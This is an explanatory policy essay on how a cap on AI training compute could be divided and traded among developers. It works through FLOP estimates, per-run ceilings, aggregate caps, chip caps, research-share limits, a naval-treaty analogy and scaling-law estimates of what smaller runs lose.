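# Dividing and trading permits for AI training compute under a cap

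## Training compute, caps and permits: what a designer needs to know first

A cap on AI training compute is a legal limit on how much computation developers may use to produce AI models. No government is known to have run one. The usual template for such a system is pollution control, where a regulator fixes total emissions, issues permits that add up to that total and lets companies trade them. This template fits AI training badly in one respect. A power station with half the permits it wants can burn roughly half the coal, but a developer with half the permits for a large model may end up with something worth far less than half as much. The designer therefore has to divide the cap among developers who need permits in large blocks.

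*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is a better target for regulation than data or algorithms, because people can copy those freely, whereas chips are physical objects. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can find it. Regulators can also restrict who gets chips and count the computation, and only a few firms make the chips. The paper warns that control over compute can concentrate power, and that progress in algorithms and hardware weakens such controls over time.

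### How to count the computation in a training run

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the compute used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed, and permits for training compute ration the distance.

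Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a research institute's public database of AI models, sets out two ways to arrive at a figure. One starts from the model. Call the number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens D (the words or pieces of words that the model processes). Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

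C ≈ 6 × N × D

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters active for that token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network.

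For a hypothetical training run with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or almost exactly 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A regulator who knows both the model and the data centre can check one figure against the other.

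Outsiders usually know neither in full, so their estimates can have large errors. Epoch AI's 90% confidence ranges span a factor of 3 either way when the developer has reported the details, a factor of 10 when someone had to make a significant assumption, and a factor of about 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges. Its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports, is in the last group. Even a factor of 3 is too imprecise for permits, since the regulator might ask a developer who owed three permits for one or for nine. The regulator would need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

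### Where a developer's compute goes

Developers use their chips for more than training in the narrow sense. Before a large run, researchers do experiments, many of which are small training runs that test a design or a mix of data. Next is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Finally, the developer serves the model to users, which is called inference.

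*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the stages after pretraining as using far less compute than pretraining. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so a designer should not assume that these stages are small. Each inference request uses little compute, but with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article.

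The best public evidence on actual shares concerns OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Most of its 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so a rule that counted only final runs would have covered less than half of OpenAI's compute that year.

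"Training compute" has no agreed definition. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The same FLOP figure in two laws can therefore refer to different amounts of compute.

### A threshold triggers duties, a cap forbids

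Most of the compute figures in current law are thresholds. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires transparency and incident reporting above it. Neither law stops anyone from training a model of any size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute should be used this way, to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it tracks risk only loosely.

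A cap makes some computation unlawful, and it comes in two forms. A per-run ceiling limits the size of any single training run. An aggregate cap limits the total computation that all holders together may use in a period. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals and separates "strict" thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight give figures, and their strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A proposal can use both kinds of threshold. In an example from *Keep the Future Human* (2023), companies must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and keep them below 10^27.

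Only an aggregate cap makes compute scarce among permit holders and so has to be divided. Under a per-run ceiling, one developer's run doesn't reduce what another may use. Both forms of cap loosen over time if nobody revises them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, so the same 10^26 FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

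As of November 2026, no country appears to have a law in force that caps training compute. The closest is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. The summary gives no compute figure, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained on more than 10^25 operations. If that is right, the pause would act as a temporary limit on the compute used in each training run. The EU uses the same figure, but only to impose extra duties for systemic risk.

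The bill is a long way from becoming law. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that it was still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but a bill that the old Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

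### Tradable permits and run licences

A tradable permit system works in a yearly cycle. The regulator sets the aggregate cap and creates permits that add up to it, each covering a stated quantity of compute. It allocates them to developers for free or by auction. During the year, developers with spare permits can sell them to developers that need more, at a price set by the market. At the end of the year, each developer surrenders, or hands back, enough permits to cover the compute it used, and pays a penalty if it falls short.

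Cap-and-trade fixes the total, unlike a credit programme, which gives each company a baseline but does not limit the sum. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) points out that emissions under a credit programme can keep rising as the economy grows. It proposes cap-and-trade for inference only, because it considers a blanket cap on development too harsh on research. Another scheme, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) attributes to Larsen and colleagues, would auction permits to build computing capacity. Neither scheme would require permits for training runs themselves.

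A run licence is permission to carry out one whole training run. The regulator assesses the developer and its plan, then grants or refuses the licence, perhaps with conditions. A developer that holds four permits and needs five can buy the fifth from a competitor, but it can't buy the missing part of a licence. The Sanders–Casar bill leans towards licensing. According to Tom's Guide, once the pause ended, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute the models the bill covers.

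Permits and licences each do something the other cannot. Permits can be traded to whoever values them most without the regulator having to know who that is, but the regulator can't learn from a permit what its holder will train, or how carefully. A licence gives the regulator a say over each run, though no information about what the run is worth. If the regulator issues only licences, room left under the cap can be used only if another whole run fits into it. A law could well require both a licence to start the run and permits to cover it.

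### What "indivisible" can mean

People who call a training run indivisible may have any of three things in mind, and the remedy is different for each.

People who call a training run indivisible may mean that engineers cannot break the computation into parts. This is only a partial obstacle, as Epoch AI notes that developers can get more compute into a run by distributing it across several clusters of chips. But spreading a run over several sites does not help a developer who is short of permits, because the total FLOP stay the same or rise slightly, and the developer owes permits for all of them.

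Or they may mean that the run is economically indivisible: the developer could train a smaller model, but it would be worth too little to justify the effort. The technical evidence on this is mixed. As compute grows, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, which suggests that a run 20% smaller gives a model only slightly worse. Practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Even if so, customers often judge results the same way, since a sum is either right or wrong. Competition can have the same effect without any jump in ability, if buyers choose the best model and ignore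 the runner-up. In either case the developer has indivisible demand, meaning that it needs a fixed quantity of permits and any smaller quantity is worth little or nothing to it.

Finally, a run may be legally indivisible because the law grants licences only for whole runs. A legislature can remove this constraint by issuing permits in smaller units, but that will not help a developer whose smaller model would be worthless anyway.

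### Four developers and ten units

The following example illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. One unit is 10^26 FLOP, the size of the run calculated above, and the aggregate cap is 10 units a year. Four developers each plan one training run. The table shows the most each developer would pay for permits to cover its whole run. A smaller run is worth nothing to the developer, an assumption that is probably harsher than reality but isolates the problem.

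| Developer | Planned run (units) | Value of the run | Value per unit | Equal share (units) | Shortfall (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $12bn | $2.0bn | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | $11bn | $2.2bn | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | $7.2bn | $1.8bn | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | $4.5bn | $1.5bn | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 18 | $34.7bn | – | 10 | 8 |

The regulator divides the cap of 10 units equally, so each of the four developers receives 2.5. Without trade, none of them can carry out its planned run, and the compute is of no use to them. D comes closest but is half a unit short. No allocation could cover every plan, since the plans add up to 18 units. The three smallest runs together need 12, so at most two of the four can go ahead.

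B's plan of five units is about the size of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4 model, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning it computes as fast as 1.5 million H100 chips. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that site alone could use up the yearly cap of 10 units in about 19 days.

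The training compute of 2026's closed frontier models is harder to estimate. Outsiders have published informal guesses, including one of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 units. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Sixteen months of growth at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, or some 40 units. This extrapolates from a single model, which may have been above the trend. On either figure, one frontier run in 2026 would need more than the example's entire cap.

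## Decide what the cap limits: the single run, the yearly total, the research share or the stock of chips

A permit market works when one company can do less so that another can do more, and the regulator accepts this because the total stays the same. Carbon trading meets this condition because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. An AI cap meets it only if the quantity it limits can be added up across developers and the regulator cares more about the total than about how much goes into any one model. Proposals for capping AI differ widely in what they limit, and that choice determines whether trading can help a developer whose share is too small.

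### A ceiling on each run

Treaty drafts tend to limit the size of a single training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of a unit in the running example. States would regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP and meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. *Taking control* (2023), an accompanying policy paper, gives two reasons for starting at 10^24 FLOP: hardware has strongly affected AI performance, and the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute.

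*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and more detailed draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models were over the 10^24 limit, and any further training run on one of them could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

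Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, with some margin for better ones. That is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They also matched the limit on unmonitored hardware to these figures. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

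The two drafts use the same number but define FLOP differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, so on a literal reading, a run in the 16-bit format common in training would count as zero FLOP. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

If the cap limits the size of each training run, a run below it doesn't reduce how much compute other developers may use. A developer would therefore pay for another's permit only if it allowed a run above the cap, which the cap is meant to prevent.

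Trading permits defeats a per-run ceiling if a developer can combine them for a single larger run. Suppose a regulator set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and gave each of 50 developers a permit for that amount. One developer could buy the other 49 permits and train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total permitted compute would not change, and the buyer would hold permits for all the compute it used, but the run would be 50 times the limit.

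Proposals that do allow larger runs leave no room for trading permission to do them. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations, and the United States or China may veto its decision. The exception is granted for what a developer plans to train, so the developer could not sell it to a company with other plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two that leave nobody to trade with, because they reserve larger runs for a single international institution. The threshold is 10^23 FLOP in Bilge's proposal and 10^24 in Miotti and Wasil's.

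### A yearly total

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposes the kind of cap that the four developers in the example face. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, and would cap their total compute. Developers would need tradable permits in units of compute, but fewer if independent evaluations showed good safeguards. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes the same mechanism for inference.

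Christoph argues that compute suits a cap with tradable permits because cloud providers already meter, log and bill it, so a regulator can check it more easily than a judgement about a model's abilities. He would enforce the scheme with random audits and rising penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. He doesn't give a figure for the cap.

Training compute adds up across developers. If D sells its 2.5 units to B, B can carry out its five-unit run, D trains nothing, and the total stays within 10.

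A cap on total compute doesn't limit how much goes into a single run. Ten runs of one unit and one run of ten units use the same amount of compute, but the large run will normally produce the most capable model. Carbon caps don't need a limit on each source, because a hundred tonnes of carbon do no more harm from one chimney than from a hundred. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and he sees permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reporting. But his scheme doesn't limit the size of a run, so a developer with enough money could buy all the permits and use them to train one model.

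Developers could also avoid needing permits by splitting their runs. If only runs above one unit count as high-stakes, a run of 1.1 units needs permits for all of it, but two runs of 0.55 units need none. Christoph lists this among the design problems still to solve. A much lower threshold would make splitting less tempting, since a developer would have to divide its run into many more pieces to stay below it.

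### A stock of chips

Regulators could also cap the hardware. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends, but does not predict, a policy called Plan A that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, participating countries can at most quadruple their production of AI chips and robots each year. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and strong demand pushes the price of a robot permit to around $200,000. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 3,000 times the capacity of Colossus 2, so the plan slows growth but is far from a freeze.

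Governments would auction the permits and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds, according to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a blog post about the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, call the mechanism "compute cap-and-trade". They say it would limit growth to a doubling each year instead of a quadrupling, but they may mean growth of the whole economy, which they put at about 85% a year in 2032–33.

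Permits under a cap on the stock of chips are easy to trade, though how to divide the cap between countries is contested. Chips can be totalled across owners, and each supplies only a tiny share of the compute for a frontier run. A chip permit also lets its holder use the chip year after year, whereas a developer uses up a compute permit by training with it.

That difference changes what happens to a developer with a small share. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the example's cap of 10 units a year corresponds to roughly 79,000 H100s in constant use. An equal split gives each of the four developers about 19,800. On those chips D finishes its three-unit run in a little over 14 months, C in 19 months, B in two years and A in almost two and a half. A small share therefore delays a model rather than preventing it. The delay can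 still be ruinous if a competitor finishes first, and to avoid it developers would probably rent chips from one another, which they could do without transferring permits.

The same arithmetic makes a chip cap a poor limit on model size. A developer can complete a ten-unit run by keeping its 19,800 chips busy for four years, or in one year by renting everybody else's chips. Plan A relies on monitoring data centres for this purpose, not on counting chips. According to *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the monitoring has to show that nobody is secretly training more capable models.

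A chip cap must also cover every chip that could train AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A leaves out consumer hardware at first. If production of that hardware were on track to about double, governments might have to extend cap-and-trade to it, redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or both.

A cap on the stock of chips also limits far more than training, because the same chips serve users. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* expects that once AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as compute and robots will be the bottleneck on economic growth, and its owners will receive a rising share of all income. Limiting chips would then limit economic growth. A government may want that, but it is a very blunt way to restrict a handful of large training runs.

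### A share of each company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how much of its compute a company spends on making AI more capable. This capabilities work includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating training data, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities. Companies would log every job on their chips and classify it as capabilities work or other work. They would convert the hours on different chips into a common measure, such as H100-equivalents, and publish the split for an outside auditor to check.

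In an example disclosure, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The website that Dean and Larsen (2026) published a day earlier under the same title puts the capabilities share at 66%, apparently because it includes the customer traffic on which the company trains. Under the limit, the capabilities share falls to 20% and customers get 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their successors) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

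Could companies trade their 15%? Not as percentages, because a percentage point means a different amount of compute at each company. The regulator first has to convert the limit into GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour:

permitted GPU-hours = 15% × number of chips × hours in the year

The table applies this to two invented companies. X has a million H100-equivalents and Y has 200,000. Y wants to sell a third of its allowance to X.

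| | X (million GPU-hours) | Y (million GPU-hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in a year | 8,760 | 1,752 | 10,512 |
| 15% limit | 1,314 | 263 | 1,577 |
| After Y sells five percentage points | 1,752 (20%) | 175 (10%) | 1,927 |
| After Y sells 88 million GPU-hours | 1,402 (16%) | 175 (10%) | 1,577 |

Trading in percentage points raises the total by 22%, even though the two percentages still add up to 30, while trading in hours does not change it. At 40% utilisation, one H100-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so X's original allowance is worth about 19 units and Y's about 3.8. Y's allowance would not cover a four-unit run even if Y gave up all its other research.

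As long as the limit is a percentage, a company that buys more chips gets a larger research allowance, so total research compute has no fixed limit. The credit programmes described earlier have the same weakness. To create a tradable cap, the regulator would have to convert each company's percentage into a fixed number of hours at the start of the year and ignore any chips the company adds later.

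Even then, trade might work against the purpose of the limit. Larsen and Dean want to slow the frontier, and the leading company sets the frontier's pace. In the table, X could buy all of Y's permits and still spend only 18% of its compute on capabilities research. If two companies were the same size, however, one could buy all of the other's permits and spend 30%. Total research compute would be what the regulator intended, but the leader would have twice as much as the 15% rule allows.

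Measurement is also difficult. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reports 15% may really be at 21%. That error might be tolerable in a rule meant to slow everyone down, but it is a problem in a market, where the hidden six points would be worth money.

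The same research group had earlier proposed minimum shares. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Companies could also trade these obligations by selling credits for hours above the minimum, but only after the same conversion.

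### Capability and speed

In November 2026 senior figures at two leading AI companies proposed limits that are not measured in compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify a first limit.

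Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own code: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, the model at 0.76 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

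A limit of this kind, unlike one on FLOP, does not loosen as algorithms improve. It also partly answers the objection that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, because prediction error falls smoothly and developers can measure it during a run. But Mint's *Explained* quotes weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists: developers use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

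Even if perplexity works as a limit, it can't be traded as a permit. A developer whose model stands at 0.76 hasn't reduced what its competitors are allowed to build, and it has no unused perplexity to sell. Suppose no model were allowed below 0.70, and one company stayed at 0.75 so that another could go to 0.65. The average would still be 0.70, but the second company would have built a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

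Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit speed. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 12 weeks, and six waits of 90 days by about a year and a half.

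Days of waiting can at least be added up, but trading them would defeat the purpose of the wait. If one company waited 28 days so that another could skip its 14, the second company would immediately use its newest model to develop the next one. The same problem applies to a rule that Lifland and colleagues suggest, under which companies doing AI research may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A regulator could auction the right to be the first to cross a limit, but only one developer could hold that licence, and losing bidders couldn't buy a fraction of it.

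One of Lifland and colleagues' other ideas is an exception. They suggest that a law might require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. Risks roughly add up, so if four companies each ran an independent risk of 1%, the public would face almost 4%. A regulator could in principle cap the total and let companies trade shares of it. But a market needs a unit that buyer, seller and regulator measure in the same way, and Lifland and colleagues call risk assessment subjective.

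### A tradable total with a fixed ceiling

An aggregate cap on training compute is therefore the best candidate for trade, and its main defect is that it allows one enormous run. A per-run ceiling cures that defect, and a law can contain both. Call the aggregate cap K, the ceiling c, and the sizes of the year's runs x₁, x₂ and so on. The law then requires:

x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ K, and every x ≤ c

The regulator enforces the cap on total training compute by issuing permits for K units, which developers can buy, sell and accumulate freely. A separate ceiling of c units applies to each run. Buying more permits doesn't raise the ceiling, and a developer with a smaller run can't sell the unused room below it. Using the whole cap takes at least K ÷ c runs, which is two if the cap is 10 units and the ceiling is five. One company could still buy all the permits and carry out both runs unless the regulator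 also limited holdings.

The ceiling also has to apply to a model's total training across runs. Otherwise a developer could train a model with five units, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run that trains the same model with five more. Scher and colleagues address this in part with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training.

Instead of issuing permits, the regulator could sell run licences, each good for one run of up to five units. Holders could resell the licences but not combine them, and issuing two would keep the total within the 10-unit cap. But a three-unit run would use up a whole licence. Three such runs need only nine units, so permits would allow all three, while the two licences would allow only two.

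In either case, better algorithms will let developers train more capable models under the same ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To hold capability constant, a ceiling of five units would have to drop to about 1.7 after one year and 0.6 after two. The regulator should announce these reductions in advance, because developers buy permits for particular runs and a lower ceiling can make a planned run illegal.

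### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and the size of each new one. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so these totals allowed exactly 15, nine and five ships of the maximum size, with no tonnage left over. A regulator who sets a ceiling and then divides the cap could likewise make each share a whole multiple of the ceiling.

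The limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, as Scher and colleagues point out, and the parties supplied inventories of their ships and promised to notify one another of replacements. The treaty also held each cruiser to 10,000 tons, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build, and the powers went on to build many close to that size. A compute treaty that limited only the size of each run could easily lead to many runs just below the limit.

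The treaty is a precedent against trade, however. It forbade the parties to sell or give a warship to another navy and had no procedure for selling unused tonnage. The powers cared about the balance between their fleets as well as the total. If the British Empire had sold Japan the right to one battleship, the total would have stayed the same, but Japan's allowance would have risen from 60% of Britain's to 71%. Governments that see AI as a source of national power may well think about compute the same way. They could let companies trade within a country and forbid sales abroad, which would preserve the balance but leave fewer buyers and sellers in each market. Japan later gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, which ceased to apply at the end of 1936.

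### A ceiling of five units in the example

Suppose the regulator now keeps the cap of 10 units and adds a ceiling of five units per run. Developer A planned a run of six, so its plan becomes illegal however many permits it buys. The table shows every pair of runs that fits under the cap. It leaves out A and B, which together would need 11 units.

| Runs | Units used | Combined value | Allowed with a ceiling of five |
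|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | $19.2bn | No |
| B and C | 9 | $18.2bn | Yes |
| A and D | 9 | $16.5bn | No |
| B and D | 8 | $15.5bn | Yes |
| C and D | 7 | $11.7bn | Yes |

Without the ceiling, the most valuable pair is A and C, which uses the whole cap. The ceiling rules out A, so the best choice becomes B and C. This reduces the value to developers by $1bn and leaves one unit idle, but it also cuts the largest run of the year from six units to five. The regulator can't judge from permit prices whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because developers bid according to what a model is worth to them, not the danger it poses to others.

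Trade still moves permits to runs below the ceiling. A can no longer use its 2.5 units, so it sells them all to B, which now has the five it needs. C buys 1.5 units from D and now has four, while D keeps one unit and does not carry out a run.

This result depends on the assumption that a smaller model is worth nothing to A. If A could cut its run to five units and keep more than $7.2bn of the original $12bn, A and B would be the most valuable pair, and together they would use the whole cap.

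## Test whether a training run can be made smaller or split

A developer with too few permits for its planned run could train a smaller model, spread the run over several permit years or several sites, or share it with other developers. Only training a smaller model reduces the total compute that needs permits. In the example, the equal share of 2.5 units is half of what B wants, so B most needs to know what it would lose by halving its run.

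### Train a smaller model

Developers measure a model's prediction errors by its loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity that Pachocki wants to limit. They calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token, then averaging over many tokens. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as models and datasets grow.

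A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models. The best known comes from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. With N parameters and D training tokens, the formula is:

loss = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

E is the irreducible part, and p, q, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer on a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. At the best combination the two reducible terms keep a fixed ratio, so they fall at the same rate as compute C grows:

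reducible loss ∝ 1/C^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

Halving compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 2^γ. The 2022 exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give γ ≈ 0.155, so the reducible loss rises by about 11%.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original formula did not fit them well. The Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give γ ≈ 0.178 and an increase of about 13%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the same data with a neural network and gets similar results for the best use of compute, but finds that the Chinchilla formula fits relatively poorly.

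The table shows what each of the four developers would lose by shrinking its run to the equal share.

| Developer | Planned run (units) | Equal share as part of plan | Rise in reducible loss, 2022 fit | Rise in reducible loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 42% | 15% | 17% |
| B | 5 | 50% | 11% | 13% |
| C | 4 | 63% | 8% | 9% |
| D | 3 | 83% | 3% | 3% |

These percentages refer only to the reducible part of the loss. On the corrected fit, B's five-unit run would end with a loss of about 1.864, of which only 0.047 is reducible. Halving the compute would raise the loss to 1.870, an increase of about a third of one percent. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, since the best model for five units would have about 2.3 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model used in the fit.

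A small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained both on two trillion tokens, so the larger one took ten times the compute. The corrected formula would put its loss only about 5% lower. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the larger model scored 84% and the smaller one 76%. On MMLU, which asks exam questions with four possible answers, the larger model scored 66% and the smaller one 42%, where guessing would give 25%.

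This happens partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. A slight rise may come from the few tokens that matter most, such as those in the step on which a proof depends. Errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts. If its error rate per step rises by 13%, to 1.13%, it succeeds in 32%. Error rates need not rise in proportion to the reducible loss, but if they did, B would complete about one-eighth fewer of these tasks, which might be enough to send its customers to a competitor.

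The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, and developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they did. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

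Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the results depend on compute. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000.

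How much of the gain a developer loses by halving its compute depends on where it is on the curve. Taking s = 1 for simplicity, a developer at C_mid would drop from 50% of the possible gain to 33%, while one at ten times C_mid would drop only from 91% to 83%. A developer near the ceiling can therefore save permits with little loss, and a better method may help it more than extra compute. In one test, using higher-precision numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%.

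These curves describe the kind of problem the model trains on, which may not be what customers pay for. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Forecast accuracy also varied with the training data and the subject of the test. A developer can therefore estimate fairly well how a smaller run will affect the model's loss, but its estimate of the effect on revenue will be much less reliable.

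### Spread the run over several years

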